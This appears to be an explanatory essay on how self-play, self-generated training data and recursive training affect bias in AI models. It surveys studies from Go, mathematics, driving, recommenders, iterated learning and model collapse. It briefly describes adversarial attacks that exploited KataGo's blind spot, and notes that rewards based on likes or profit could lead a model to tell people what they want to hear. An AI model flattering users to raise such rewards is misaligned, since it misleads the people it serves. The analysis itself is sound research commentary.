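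The most effective trick was to get KataGo to connect its stones in a ring and then surround the ring. KataGo rated the ring as safe until it could no longer be saved. Human players learned to use the trick without help from a computer. Such positions presumably arose too rarely in KataGo's self-play games for the results to correct the error.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024) tried three repairs: training on hand-built examples of the trick, training against a series of new attackers, and changing the network's design. Some stopped the known attacks, but none withstood newly trained attackers, most of which found new versions of the ring.

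So self-play can produce its own errors while it removes human ones. KataGo did not learn this blind spot from human teachers, and only an opponent from outside the self-play loop revealed it.

### Checked answers in place of game results

Mathematics and programming provide outcomes to learn from, as games do, because a computer can check a proof or run a program. Silver and Sutton's main example is AlphaProof, the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started from around 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians and generated 100 million more by interacting with a formal proving system. Only about one in a thousand of the proofs was therefore human, and the checker rejected any wrong step, including those people often make.

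The Chinese company DeepSeek applied the idea to a general language model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which it described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The model wrote a group of solutions to each problem. Simple rules checked the final answers to mathematics problems against the known answers, and test cases checked the programs. Training then made solutions that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. The model saw no worked solutions by people during this training. Its accuracy on a single attempt at AIME 2024, a hard school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to more than 70%.

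People had still chosen the problems. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) removed that step too. A single model both sets programming puzzles and solves them. In some it has to predict a program's output, in others it has to find an input that gives a certain output, and in others it has to write the program from examples. A Python interpreter runs the code to check that a puzzle is valid and that the answer is right. If $\bar r$ is the solver's average success rate on a puzzle, the reward for setting it is

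$$r_{\text{propose}}=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } \bar r=0 \text{ or } \bar r=1\\ 1-\bar r & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

so the model earns most for puzzles that it can solve, but only occasionally. This training raised the average score of a 7-billion-parameter coding model on mathematics and programming tests by about 10 points.

The "zero" in both names refers only to this last stage of training. DeepSeek-R1-Zero started from a model that had trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, and the Qwen2.5 models behind *Absolute Zero* had trained on up to 18 trillion. AlphaGo Zero started with random parameters, whereas these language models started with whatever stereotypes and misconceptions their training text contained. A reward for correct code gives no direct feedback on those, so a model could become much better at mathematics in this way and still describe nurses and surgeons as it did before.

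DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reasoning was also hard to read and mixed several languages, because its reward rules scored the answer and put little weight on how the model reached it. DeepSeek needed human examples to make the released model's reasoning readable. It trained the model on a few thousand of them before the reinforcement learning, and added a reward for staying in one language.

### Driving with thirty minutes of human data

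Cornelisse and colleagues measured how much human data it takes to fix this kind of mismatch in driving. In their simulator, up to 32 road users each try to reach a destination. The reward is $+1$ for arriving and $-1$ for colliding or leaving the road. A single network controls all of them and learns from 20 billion steps, about 63 years of driving.

In the version with human data, they first trained a small model, the anchor, to imitate recorded human drivers. They then kept it fixed and added a penalty to the self-play training objective:

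$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathcal{L}_{\text{self-play}}(\theta)+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{o}\bigl[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(\tau(\cdot\mid o)\,\Vert\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid o)\bigr)\bigr]$$

The penalty grows as the driving model $\pi_\theta$ gives different probabilities to actions than the anchor $\tau$ does in a situation $o$, and $\lambda$ sets how much this counts. To test the result, they put the trained model in one car and had all other road users repeat their recorded movements. These are the results on 10,000 new scenarios:

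| Human driving data | Collisions it caused | All collisions | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1% | 2.7% | 0.6% |
| 10 minutes | 1.4% | 3.9% | 1.4% |
| 30 minutes | 0.7% | 2.0% | 1.4% |
| 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.6% | 1.2% |
| 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.4% | 1.1% |

The model trained with 30 minutes of human data caused a third as many collisions as the pure self-play model. It also caused fewer than a model trained to imitate 52 days of human driving, which caused collisions in 1.6% of scenarios. Its collisions were also less severe than those of the pure self-play model, with 2.0% involving a change of speed above 15 miles per hour, compared with 23.3%.

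The human data made the car safer for other people, but the car also left the road more than twice as often. The share of trips completed without either kind of failure was nearly the same, at 96.7% with no human data and 96.8% with 30 minutes.

It is also unclear whether the difference was mainly one of convention, as in the example of left and right. The self-play model's most visible fault was that it drove too hastily. It finished its trips in 38 steps on average, compared with 64 with human data, and squeezed through narrow gaps. Cornelisse and colleagues attribute this to the reward, which is worth more the sooner the car arrives. Such a reward would likely produce aggressive driving even if there were only one convention to learn.

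The recorded road users could not brake or swerve to avoid the car, so the test provides little evidence of how live drivers would respond. The "no human data" row also needs qualification, because the road maps, starting positions and destinations all came from recordings of real traffic. Javed similarly says in the Sequoia interview that driving simulators depend on engineers who keep repairing them when they fail to match the real world.

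The final model drove much better than the anchor it was pulled towards, which may be the most useful result for inherited bias. It could take human habits from the anchor while the reward corrected at least some of the anchor's mistakes. But the reward can only correct mistakes it can detect. A human habit that never causes a collision, such as yielding less readily to some pedestrians than to others, could pass from the anchor to the final model.

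### Self-play against popularity bias

*SPRec* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses a form of self-play to reduce a bias in language models that recommend films, books, music and games. These models tend to recommend the same few popular items to everybody.

Direct preference optimisation can strengthen this tendency. For a recommender, the better answer in each pair is an item that the user really chose, and developers usually pick the worse one at random from the catalogue. Let $p(y\mid x)$ be how often users with history $x$ chose item $y$, let $q(y\mid x)$ be how often $y$ serves as the worse answer, and let $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ be the model before this step. Gao and colleagues prove that the best solution is

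$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{p(y\mid x)}{q(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

where $\beta$, usually between 0 and 1, limits how far the model moves. Say that users choose one film three times as often as another, and that the model already recommends them in that proportion. With random worse answers and $\beta=0.5$, the popular film ends up with 27 times as many recommendations as the other one.

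SPRec uses the model's own current recommendations as the worse answers. In each round, the model recommends an item for every user history in the training data. It then trains first on the items users chose, and next on pairs of the user's choice and its own recommendation. An item that the model recommends too often also appears often as a worse answer, which lowers its probability. In the formula, $q$ is now the model's own distribution, and the model stops changing only when it recommends each item as often as users chose it, so the two films would stay at three to one.

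The starting point in this comparison is BIGRec, a language model fine-tuned only on users' choices:

| Dataset | Share of the three most recommended items, BIGRec | Same, SPRec | Share of distinct items, BIGRec | Same, SPRec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens (films) | 25.6% | 15.1% | 19.4% | 28.1% |
| Goodreads (books) | 31.7% | 21.7% | 14.2% | 20.9% |
| CDs and Vinyl (music) | 26.0% | 16.7% | 32.0% | 38.6% |
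| Steam (games) | 39.1% | 25.6% | 19.4% | 29.3% |

SPRec was also slightly more accurate than BIGRec on all four datasets, though on Goodreads several other methods were more accurate still.

To find out whether self-play was responsible, Gao and colleagues ran the same procedure with random answers, instead of the model's own output, as the worse answers. The three most recommended items then made up 22.2% of recommendations on MovieLens, 33.8% on Goodreads and 25.4% on CDs and Vinyl, so the model's own output made a large difference on those datasets. On Steam the share was 25.3%, slightly better than with self-play. When they left out the separate training on users' choices, the top three items on MovieLens fell to 8.4% of recommendations, but the model found the user's next film half as often.

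This is a real reduction in bias, and it comes from an unusual use of self-generated data. The model learns to move away from its own output and towards records of what people did. Gao and colleagues correctly say that SPRec needs no additional data, but it still relies on the users' recorded choices, which determine where the correction stops. SPRec can therefore remove popularity bias that the model added. If the users' own choices are skewed, for instance because a shop advertised some items more heavily, the method trains the model towards that skew too.

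### What could replace the game result on social questions

Unlike a game, a debate about taxes produces no score to learn from. Silver and Sutton accept that a single measured reward would not suit a general-purpose assistant. They suggest that a second neural network could compute the reward from the user's goal and measurements of the world. For somebody who wants to get fitter, it might combine heart rate, sleep and steps. Users would also report how satisfied they were, and this feedback would correct the choice of measurements. A small amount of human data could then guide a large amount of learning from outcomes.

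The best defence of this view on political questions is probably that people would choose the aims, and the model would use outcomes to test beliefs about how to reach them. Many inherited biases contain a factual claim that can turn out to be false. A model that has picked up the idea that women make worse surgeons could predict patients' recovery and drop the idea when the predictions fail. It could also predict how a rent cap will affect the number of homes on the market, and learn from its errors instead of from either side's slogans.

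Learning from real-world outcomes would help with some biases, but these outcomes are scarce. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in three days, while a city introduces a rent cap once, and nobody can observe what would have happened there without it. A simulator could supply more cases, but its designers would have to build in the disputed assumptions. Training can also reward a model for agreeing with the majority of its own answers, but this adds no outside information.

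Recorded outcomes can also be biased. If a company rewards a hiring model for picking people who later get promoted, and its managers favor men when promoting, the model will learn to rank men higher. More data would reinforce this pattern. The reward is an outcome in Silver and Sutton's sense, since it measures what happened after the decision, but the managers' prejudice helped to produce it.

User satisfaction has a similar weakness. Readers on the left and right may each be more satisfied with news that leans their way, so a model that learns from their feedback could acquire a different slant for each audience. Silver and Sutton's list of possible reward signals includes likes, sales and profit, all of which a model can raise by telling people what they want to hear.

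Even if outcome data were plentiful and accurate, somebody would have to decide how much each outcome counts. Two developers could agree on how a rent cap affects tenants, landlords and people looking for a home, but give these groups different weights and train models that recommend opposite policies.

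## The view that bias settles at the model's own level

On many social questions, a training loop has no game result or test to learn from. If it also gets no new human data, only the learner's own tendency to favour some conclusions over others acts on every generation. The third view is that this tendency determines where bias ends up. Bias would then fall over the generations if the first data are more biased than the model, and rise if they are less biased.

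### Where a chain of learners ends up

The idea comes from research on language change. Everybody learns a language from people who once had to learn it themselves, a process known as iterated learning. Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, worked out where it leads. In their model, each learner sees some data $d$, such as a few sentences, settles on a hypothesis $h$ about the language they came from, and produces new sentences for the next learner. The learner weighs the hypotheses by Bayes' rule:

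$$p(h\mid d)\propto p(d\mid h)\,p(h)$$

The prior $p(h)$ is the probability the learner assigns to a hypothesis $h$ before seeing the data $d$, and $p(d\mid h)$ is the probability of the data if the hypothesis is true.

Suppose that all the learners share a prior, and that each picks a hypothesis at random, with the probability that Bayes' rule gives it. Griffiths and Kalish proved that the chain then converges to the prior. If a language has a prior probability of 60%, a learner late in the chain has a 60% chance of speaking it, whatever the first learner heard. The central step of the proof is that a generation whose hypotheses follow the prior passes that distribution on unchanged:

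$$\sum_d p(h'\mid d)\sum_h p(d\mid h)\,p(h)=\sum_d p(h'\mid d)\,p(d)=p(h')$$

Chains that start elsewhere move towards the prior, because the first data are a single piece of evidence while the prior influences every learner. However, if the data always identify the language with certainty, every learner keeps the language the chain started with.

For an example with numbers, take a model that writes stories about doctors, and let $x$ be the share of stories in which the doctor is a man. Each new model learns from 80 of the previous model's stories, but it behaves as though it had also read 20 others, 12 of them about men. The next share is then

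$$\frac{12+80x}{100}$$

A chain that starts at 0.9 goes to 0.84 and then 0.79. One that starts at 0.3 goes to 0.36 and then 0.41. Both approach 0.6, and the remaining distance shrinks by a fifth in each generation, so after ten generations they are at 0.63 and 0.57. (These are averages over many chains. If the learners sample, a single chain keeps moving around 0.6, and is within 11 points of it about two-thirds of the time.)

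With 980 stories per generation instead of 80, the end point is the same, but the distance to it shrinks by only 2% per generation and takes 34 generations to halve. A short experiment with a lot of data per generation could therefore show almost no movement even if the theory is right.

Kalish, Griffiths and Lewandowsky (2007), in *Iterated Learning*, tested the prediction by having people learn a mathematical function from data that earlier participants had produced. The chains of learners converged to the participants' own expectations, as predicted.

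### Learners who choose the likeliest hypothesis

The result changes if learners always choose the hypothesis they consider most probable. Griffiths and Kalish illustrate this with two languages that describe some objects the same way and others differently. Suppose the languages agree half the time, speakers make a mistake in 5% of their remarks, and each learner hears one remark. The prior gives the first language a 60% probability.

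When the remark is about an object on which the languages agree, it gives no evidence for either language. A learner who samples will still pick the second language 40% of the time, but one who chooses the more likely language never will. By Griffiths and Kalish's formulas, a chain of samplers ends with 60% of learners speaking the first language, and a chain of maximisers ends with 95%. The maximisers would also end at 95% if their prior were 51% or 90%. Maximising can therefore amplify a slight preference into near-uniformity, even though the learners' prior never changes.

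The effect of choosing the likeliest hypothesis also depends on what the hypotheses are. It is large when the learner chooses between mutually exclusive rules. In the story example, the learner estimates a share, and choosing the likeliest share would move the end point only from 0.60 to 0.61.

The theory can support either the settling view or the amplification view, depending on how a model turns what it has learned into output. Sampling at a temperature of 1 is closer to the case that supports settling. Sampling at low temperatures is closer to the case that supports amplification, and Griffiths and Kalish note that one can also interpret the ordinary training of neural networks as a search for the most likely hypothesis.

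### Chains of language models

In *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution*, Ren, Guo and colleagues (2024) applied the likeliest-hypothesis version to language models. They argue that a model that reads examples in its prompt and then writes more behaves roughly like a Bayesian learner. A chain of such models should end at the hypothesis with the highest prior. If a filter or a task rules out some hypotheses, the chain should end at whichever remaining hypothesis has the highest prior.

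One test used a puzzle about which of five objects switch on a light. A model read some examples, wrote down a rule, and used it to produce new examples for the next copy of the model. To plant a bias, Ren and colleagues renamed one object "screen" and told the model to turn off the screen after the experiment. This instruction is irrelevant to the puzzle, but it makes "screen: off" more natural to write. They tried six prompts that varied in how strongly they planted the bias. When the examples gave little evidence about the rule, five of the six prompts led to near-certainty that the screen did not switch on the light. The planted bias dominated less easily when the evidence was stronger.

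The copies' rules also came to fit the original data less well. By the end of the chains with an older version of GPT-3.5, the rules fit an average of 4.8 of the eight original examples. The average was 7.7 when an outside program checked each rule against those examples and the model could revise it.

In another test, the model invented acronyms, starting from a set of 20. Models tend to produce common words, and the share of acronyms that were common words rose. When that share started at 20% to 50%, it ended above 92%, and when it started at 10%, it ended at 44%. Ren and colleagues then showed the model only uncommon acronyms as examples, which limited the final shares to between 22% and 50%. They write that this pushed the share below its starting value, but that happened from only one of the five starting points.

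Neither test changed the models' weights. In a third, Ren and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on its own answers over several rounds, with another model ranking the answers by helpfulness. The answers grew much longer than after ordinary training on human preferences. Telling the ranking model to prefer concise answers slowed this growth. Models that rank answers tend to favour long ones, so the growth may reflect the ranking model's preference at least as much as Llama-2-7B's prior.

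### Reading out a model's prior

If a chain ends at the prior, running one can show what the prior is. *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (Zhu and Griffiths, 2024) used this method on GPT-4. In one task, the model read the current age of a random man and predicted how long he would live. A program then drew a new age at random between 1 and the predicted lifespan and asked again. Zhu and Griffiths ran 100 chains of 12 steps at a temperature of 1. The starting ages could be as high as 150, but the predictions had stabilised by the second step.

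The priors looked similar to those psychologists had found in people with the same method, for quantities such as film lengths and cake baking times. Zhu and Griffiths had to compare them by eye because the human results were available only as graphs. They also checked whether a prior from the chains could predict GPT-4's answers to separate questions about cause and effect. The prior predicted them slightly better than assuming no preference, with a correlation of 0.79 against 0.72 for causes that prevent something and 0.86 against 0.85 for causes that produce something.

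In another task, GPT-4 saw the results of ten coin flips and predicted the number of heads in 100 more. Most of its chains ended with coins that landed heads nearly always or nearly never, which would be an implausible belief about real coins.

*Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (Cui and Yu, 2025) offers a simpler explanation. Sampling error can remove a small group from a dataset. If the model has no prior bias about coins and just repeats the proportion it has seen, this error alone will bring every chain to all heads or all tails. The starting proportion affects how often each outcome occurs, so a chain that begins with seven heads in ten ends at all heads 70% of the time.

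Cui and Yu therefore ran chains from different starting points. The end point depended on the start for GPT-4o-mini, but not for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku or Llama-3.1-70B. The two Claude models settled near a fair coin. GPT-4o nearly always finished at all heads, apparently because it avoided predicting zero heads. Gemma-2-2b-it, a small Google model, had the opposite tendency. On questions about lifespans, every model reached the same distribution from every start. Whether a chain reveals a prior can thus depend on the question as well as the model, and a stable end point is weak evidence of a prior unless the chains started from different points.

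Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026), in *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, introduce a newer method that doesn't use chains. They record the probabilities that a model gives to a fixed set of answers, such as "male", "female" and "unknown", then estimate the preference that remains after accounting for the evidence in each question. As a test, they showed small Gemma and Llama models random strings of letters and asked how far along the alphabet somebody had shifted the original text. There was no original text, so no answer was better than another, yet each model had its own clear favourites. Cheng and colleagues designed the method for questions that test for social stereotypes, and they stress that the result summarises a model's behaviour and is not something stored inside it.

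### A test on gender bias

Kattamuri, Vats and colleagues (2025), in *Equilibrium Dynamics and Mitigation of Gender Bias in Synthetically Generated Data*, tested whether gender bias in text from Gemma-2-2b-it settles at a stable level. They started with 50 instructions, such as "Describe the responsibilities of a nurse", and had the model write five new ones from each at a temperature of 0.7. They repeated this with each new set, and the third generation contained 6,250 instructions. They never retrained the model, so its prior stayed fixed, as the theory requires.

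Kattamuri and colleagues used three sets of starting instructions, with a low, medium or high share of stereotyped occupations, and scored the results in two ways. The first uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. An instruction counts as biased if its embedding is clearly closer to the average embedding of the starting instructions about typically male jobs than to the average for typically female jobs, or vice versa. The second takes the instructions with gendered language and calculates the share that pair an occupation with the stereotypical pronoun.

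| Starting set | Measure | Start | Generation 1 | Generation 2 | Generation 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Embeddings | 0.080 | 0.112 | 0.120 | 0.109 |
| Medium | Embeddings | 0.180 | 0.144 | 0.138 | 0.134 |
| High | Embeddings | 0.273 | 0.241 | 0.226 | 0.203 |
| Low | Words | 0.200 | 0.167 | 0.267 | 0.342 |
| Medium | Words | 0.467 | 0.560 | 0.557 | 0.579 |
| High | Words | 0.542 | 0.545 | 0.542 | 0.535 |

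Kattamuri and colleagues conclude from the embeddings that the model has its own level of bias, between 0.11 and 0.13. The low run rose and the other two fell, which fits that conclusion. But the runs had not met, and the high run was still at 0.203. The gap between the high and low runs shrank by 33% in the first generation, 18% in the second and 11% in the third. Under the formula for the doctor stories, it would shrink by the same percentage each generation. All three runs, including the low one, were falling at the end. Longer chains might have met near 0.12, met somewhere lower, or stayed apart.

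On the word measure, by contrast, the datasets in the low and medium runs became more stereotyped, and the high run barely changed. This could also be a drift towards a common level, but that level would be around 0.55. The same model can therefore have a level that looks reassuring on one measure and bad on another.

The embedding measure's reference points are averages of instructions about jobs such as nurse and engineer, so it can also count an ordinary instruction about nursing as biased even if the instruction doesn't mention women. A falling score may only mean that the model is generating instructions about other topics.

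The researchers also tried to reduce the bias by pairing each gendered instruction with a gender-swapped version, so that a female engineer appeared alongside a male one. To measure the effect, they trained a simple classifier to predict from an embedding whether an instruction was male- or female-associated. The difference between the two predicted probabilities gave a third score, the "downstream" score. It averaged 0.207 for the unmodified data and 0.018 with gender-swapping. Removing strongly stereotyped instructions gave 0.192, and adding neutral ones to match the size of the swapped dataset gave 0.219.

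That is a large difference, but if every instruction has a partner of the other gender, the two probabilities will be about equal almost by construction. The score shows that swapping balanced the dataset, but it doesn't measure how a model trained on the dataset would treat men and women. It also ranked the unmodified datasets in the wrong order, with 0.424 for the low starting set and 0.057 for the high one. On the embedding measure, the swapped data looked more biased than the unmodified data, though the difference was not statistically significant.

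People chose which words to swap and decided that the genders should appear equally often, so the swapped data did not come from the model alone.

### Ten generations from the same starting model

If each round of training continues from the previous round's model, the learner's prior changes along with the data, and the theory no longer guarantees a fixed end point. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, avoided this problem by training the same base model afresh in each of ten generations, on 50,000 passages that the previous generation had written. They did this with Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, and repeated each version five times. They measured the structure of the language, not social bias, but their design is much closer to the theory than those of most training experiments.

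Their main score measures whether sentences with similar meanings also have similar grammatical structures. Human text scores 0.43. In the experiment with people, participants had arrived at much the same function wherever the chain began, and Guo and colleagues wanted to see whether language models would also end up in one place. One set of Llama chains started from ordinary human text, the other from artificial text with a perfectly regular grammar:

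| First data | Start | Generation 3 | Generation 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human text | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.31 |
| Regular artificial text | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.33 |

The difference shrank from 0.11 to 0.02, which is better evidence for a common end point than the Gemma experiment. It isn't conclusive, because the scores were still falling, and Guo and colleagues estimate that the chains would need about 17 generations to get 95% of the way to a stable state. Model collapse was also degrading both kinds of text, which might have made them more alike even without a shared preference. The scores also rose before they fell, which doesn't fit the steady amplification that Ren and colleagues predicted.

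Other results show that a model's level can be far from the human one. The share of regular forms among a set of English verbs rose from 0.62 to 0.87, compared with 0.61 in human text. By the third generation, the models were replacing rare irregular forms such as "wrung" with regular ones such as "wringed", which few people write. They were applying a general rule where human writers keep an exception, rather than exaggerating a majority habit in the data.

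Guo and colleagues also tested whether filtering the passages changes the outcome. Keeping a random 70% left the final structure score at 0.33, about the same as with no filter. Keeping the 70% that a larger Llama model rated best gave a score of 0.48. The ratings were based on whether a reader could answer questions from a passage, whether it contradicted itself, and whether a summary preserved its meaning. Using a judge from a different model family gave 0.47.

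The final score also varied with temperature. Without a filter, it was 0.24 at a temperature of 0.5 and 0.37 at a temperature of 1. Some of this difference may reflect speed, since everything happened sooner at low temperatures. Still, the level at which bias settles seems to depend on the whole procedure, including the sampling and the filter, and not on the model alone.

For social bias, the nearest equivalent is the seeded run in which Proskurina and colleagues restarted from the same checkpoint each time. The equal-opportunity gap jumped in the first round and, apart from a dip in the third, stayed near that level, as it would if bias settled. But all their runs began with the same gap, so nobody knows whether a much wider one would have narrowed.

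### Where the model's prior comes from

The main objection to this view is that a pretrained model's prior comes largely from human data. Ren and colleagues attribute the prior to the enormous body of text the model was trained on and the instructions in the prompt. Griffiths and Kalish had already warned against treating the prior as innate. They use the term for everything that makes a hypothesis easier or harder to adopt, including what the learner picked up from other data.

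If so, settling at the model's own level can mean returning to an inherited bias. Suppose a developer trains the model from the earlier example on a balanced set of doctor stories, with a share of 0.5. The share rises to 0.52, then 0.54, and eventually 0.6. This bias comes from the human text the model learned from before, although it looks as if the self-generated data created it. For the same reason, the model would reduce the bias in a dataset that began at 0.9.

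A prior can also come from a source other than human text. *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals* (2026) describes chains of small neural networks that learned quantifiers, which are words like "all" and "most". The chains started with randomly generated quantifiers, but over 300 generations they could arrive at the orderly kind that human languages favour. "At least three" is orderly because it stays true if the number goes up, unlike "exactly three". The first networks had only random data to learn from, so the preference must have come from how such networks learn.

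Researchers can even build a language model's prior without human writing. *Learning to Learn a Language* (2026) trained a model only on artificial sequences, each in a newly invented "language", and the model could then pick up patterns in natural language from its prompt. Such a model cannot have inherited stereotypes from its pretraining text, but it could still copy them from what people write in the prompt.

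For ordinary models, the level can differ from both human beliefs and the real world. GPT-4's prior for how long pharaohs reigned was more accurate than that of the human participants, who tend to overestimate the length. Gadhia (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, asked versions of the open model OLMo 3 for stories about people with a given job and education, without stating their gender. The share of women in the stories was higher than in the US workforce, except in heavily male-dominated occupations. The image generators that Gupta and Brown tested produced too few women. If the settling view is right, recursive training from the same starting data could therefore raise the share of women with one model and lower it with another.

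None of this shows how much of a model's level is inherited. The excess of women in OLMo 3's stories could come from the books and web pages it was first trained on, from later training, or from both. Zhu and Griffiths say it remains unclear how models acquire humanlike priors from text.

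## Whether a model copies or exaggerates its data, and what human data in the mix prevents

A model can learn the proportions in its data perfectly and still exaggerate them in its output. *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2023) illustrates this with photos of women who work in healthcare. The photos don't show whether each woman is a doctor or a nurse, and two thirds are labelled "nurse". A classifier that always picks the likeliest label will label every new photo "nurse". When its labelled photos have doubled the size of the dataset, the share of "nurse" labels will have risen from 67% to 83%, and another doubling would bring it to 92%. A classifier that samples labels in the proportions it has learned would label two thirds of the new photos "nurse", keeping the share at 67%.

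The classifier that exaggerates is also more accurate. It labels 67% of these photos correctly. The classifier that samples labels only 56% correctly, because it calls a third of the nurses doctors and two thirds of the doctors nurses. A developer who compares the two on accuracy alone will choose the one that distorts the next dataset.

### How sampling settings sharpen a majority

Generative models usually fall somewhere between these two classifiers, and the temperature setting determines where. If a model has learned a probability of $p$ for one of two options, it produces that option at temperature $T$ with probability

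$$\frac{p^{1/T}}{p^{1/T}+(1-p)^{1/T}}$$

Sampling at temperature $T$ raises the odds to the power $1/T$. At a temperature of 0.5, odds of 2 to 1 become 4 to 1, so a share of 2/3 becomes 0.80. If the next model learns only from this output and also samples at 0.5, the odds become 16 to 1, a share of 0.94. One generation later they are 256 to 1, a share above 0.99. After three generations, a third of the original data has almost vanished, although every model learned its data perfectly. The change is slower at a temperature of 0.9, where the share is 0.76 after five generations and 0.88 after ten.

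Temperatures above 1 have the opposite effect. At a temperature of 2, a share of 2/3 becomes 0.59, and further rounds move it towards an even split. *Preventing Model Collapse* (Marchi, Silvestre and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier analysis in which loops without fresh data ended with either a single outcome taking over or all outcomes becoming equally likely. A high temperature would therefore even out a gender skew, but it would also make false statements as common as true ones.

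Many developers also restrict a language model to its most likely next words. Xie and Hu point out that a tight restriction removes rare content too.

The formula applies to a single choice, but a language model makes a choice for every token. If the gender of a doctor in a story depends only on one "he" or "she", the share will move as in the example, but the effect could be larger or smaller if the gender also depends on several earlier words.

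### A limit on how far the bias can grow

Taori and Hashimoto call a learning method uniformly faithful if a model's output has nearly the same bias as the data it learned from. The faithfulness error $\delta$ is the largest average difference allowed between the two. In the nurse example, the difference is 33 points for the first classifier and zero for the one that samples. The method has to stay within $\delta$ for any mix of labels, because the mix changes as the loop runs.

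In their loop, the developer keeps all earlier data and adds $m$ human-labelled and $k$ model-labelled examples in each round, then trains a new model on everything. They prove that the model's bias can never differ from that of the human labels by more than

$$\frac{m+k}{m}\,\delta$$

A loop that has run until its extra bias stops changing shows why. The human examples have none of the extra bias, so mixing them in leaves only a fraction $k/(m+k)$ of it in the training data, equal to the share of examples that the model labelled. Training on this data then adds at most $\delta$. The extra bias is stable when training adds as much as the human examples remove, so it is at most $(m+k)/m$ times $\delta$.

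Suppose a developer adds 1,000 human and 4,000 model-labelled examples per round, and the faithfulness error is 0.02. The extra bias then has a limit of five times 0.02, or 0.10. At that point, the training data has four fifths of the extra bias, 0.08, and training adds the missing 0.02. With equal numbers of human and model-labelled examples, the limit would be 0.04, and with no new human examples there would be no limit.

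### Dogs, cooks and toxic sentences

Taori and Hashimoto compared this limit with the results of three experiments. In the first, half of an image classifier's training pictures showed dogs, and the dataset grew from 50,000 to 500,000 pictures over 90 rounds. The share of pictures that the classifier called dogs rose by only 0.8 percentage points when it labelled 80% of the new pictures, and by 0.3 points when it labelled half of them, both within the limit. The classifiers also became slightly more accurate because they had more data.

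Taori and Hashimoto use a conjecture from earlier research to explain why this classifier did not exaggerate, even though it always chose the likeliest label. The conjecture is that a network that fits its training data exactly will behave as though it were sampling. Roughly, it gives an unclear picture the label of some similar-looking training picture, and across many pictures those labels occur in the original proportions.

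The result was worse in the second experiment, where the model had to identify the activity in a photo and the people taking part. For activities that the dataset mostly shows with women, such as cooking, 70% of the human labels were female. After 16 rounds, the model's figure was 97% when it labelled 80% of the new photos and 95% when it labelled half of them. Over the same rounds, the model's labels for activities that the dataset mostly shows with men became more male.

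However, most of this increase happened before the feedback loop began. The first model, trained only on human labels, already labelled 90% of the people as female. Feedback added only another five to seven points, perhaps because the share was already close to 100%. With a faithfulness error of 20 points, the limit allows any figure up to 100%, so it does not help here.

In the third experiment, GPT-2 completed sentences from the web, some of them toxic. Each round added 1,000 human continuations and 4,000 from the model. Taori and Hashimoto compared nucleus sampling, which samples from the most likely words, with beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation. They measured toxicity and also counted quotation marks, because the model's repetitive text tended to be full of them.

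| Method | Toxic continuations, first model | Toxic, last model | Quotation marks per text, first model | Quotation marks, last model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nucleus sampling | 14.5% | 14.5% | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Beam search | 14.5% | 11.5% | 2.5 | 5.7 |

In the human text, 23% of the continuations were toxic, and the average number of quotation marks was 0.1. Sampling was more stable than beam search, as the nurse example would suggest. Beam search exceeded the theoretical limit for quotation marks, which is possible because beam search doesn't meet the proof's conditions.

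More surprisingly, toxicity fell under beam search. Taori and Hashimoto count this as amplification because the model moved further from the human text, but few developers would object to it. Most human continuations were not toxic, so choosing the most probable text probably favours harmless continuations. Exaggerating the majority makes a bias worse when most of the data is biased, but can reduce it when the biased content is in the minority.

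They also tried to make beam search more faithful by training the model for five times as many steps, until it had nearly memorised its data. The last model then produced 0.8 quotation marks per text instead of 5.7. But its text was less coherent, scoring 0.26 instead of 0.35, and its memorisation rate rose from 11% to 25%.

### Keeping the human data or replacing it

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared replacement with accumulation in loops that get no new human data. They used linear regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of inputs. The first model has some error $E$ because its human data is limited and noisy. It then labels data for the second model, with fresh noise, and so on. Under replacement, every generation adds another $E$, so the error after $n$ generations is $nE$. Under accumulation, it is

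$$E\left(1+\frac{1}{4}+\frac{1}{9}+\dots+\frac{1}{n^2}\right)<\frac{\pi^2}{6}\,E\approx1.64\,E$$

When data accumulates, the data from generation $i$ makes up only $1/i$ of the total, so its noise has $1/i$ of the effect and adds $1/i^2$ as much squared error as it would under replacement. After 100 generations, the squared error is 1.63 times that of the first model if the data accumulates, compared with 100 times if each generation's data replaces the last.

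Part of this advantage comes from having more data. To check how much, Gerstgrasser and colleagues considered a developer who discards all earlier data but generates a larger dataset each time, matching the size of the accumulated one. The error still has no upper limit without the old data, but it grows only with the logarithm of the number of generations, to about 5.2 times the original after 100.

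In the same study, small language models were trained from scratch on *TinyStories*, a collection of simple children's stories. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the stories, so they only stand in for human data. When generated stories replaced the earlier training data, the models became worse at predicting the original stories, and they declined faster at a temperature of 0.3 than at 1. When generated stories were added to the earlier data instead, the models stayed as good or improved. For image generators trained on faces, adding generated images to the earlier data only slowed the decline. The faces still varied in major ways, such as gender, but details such as glasses seemed to disappear.

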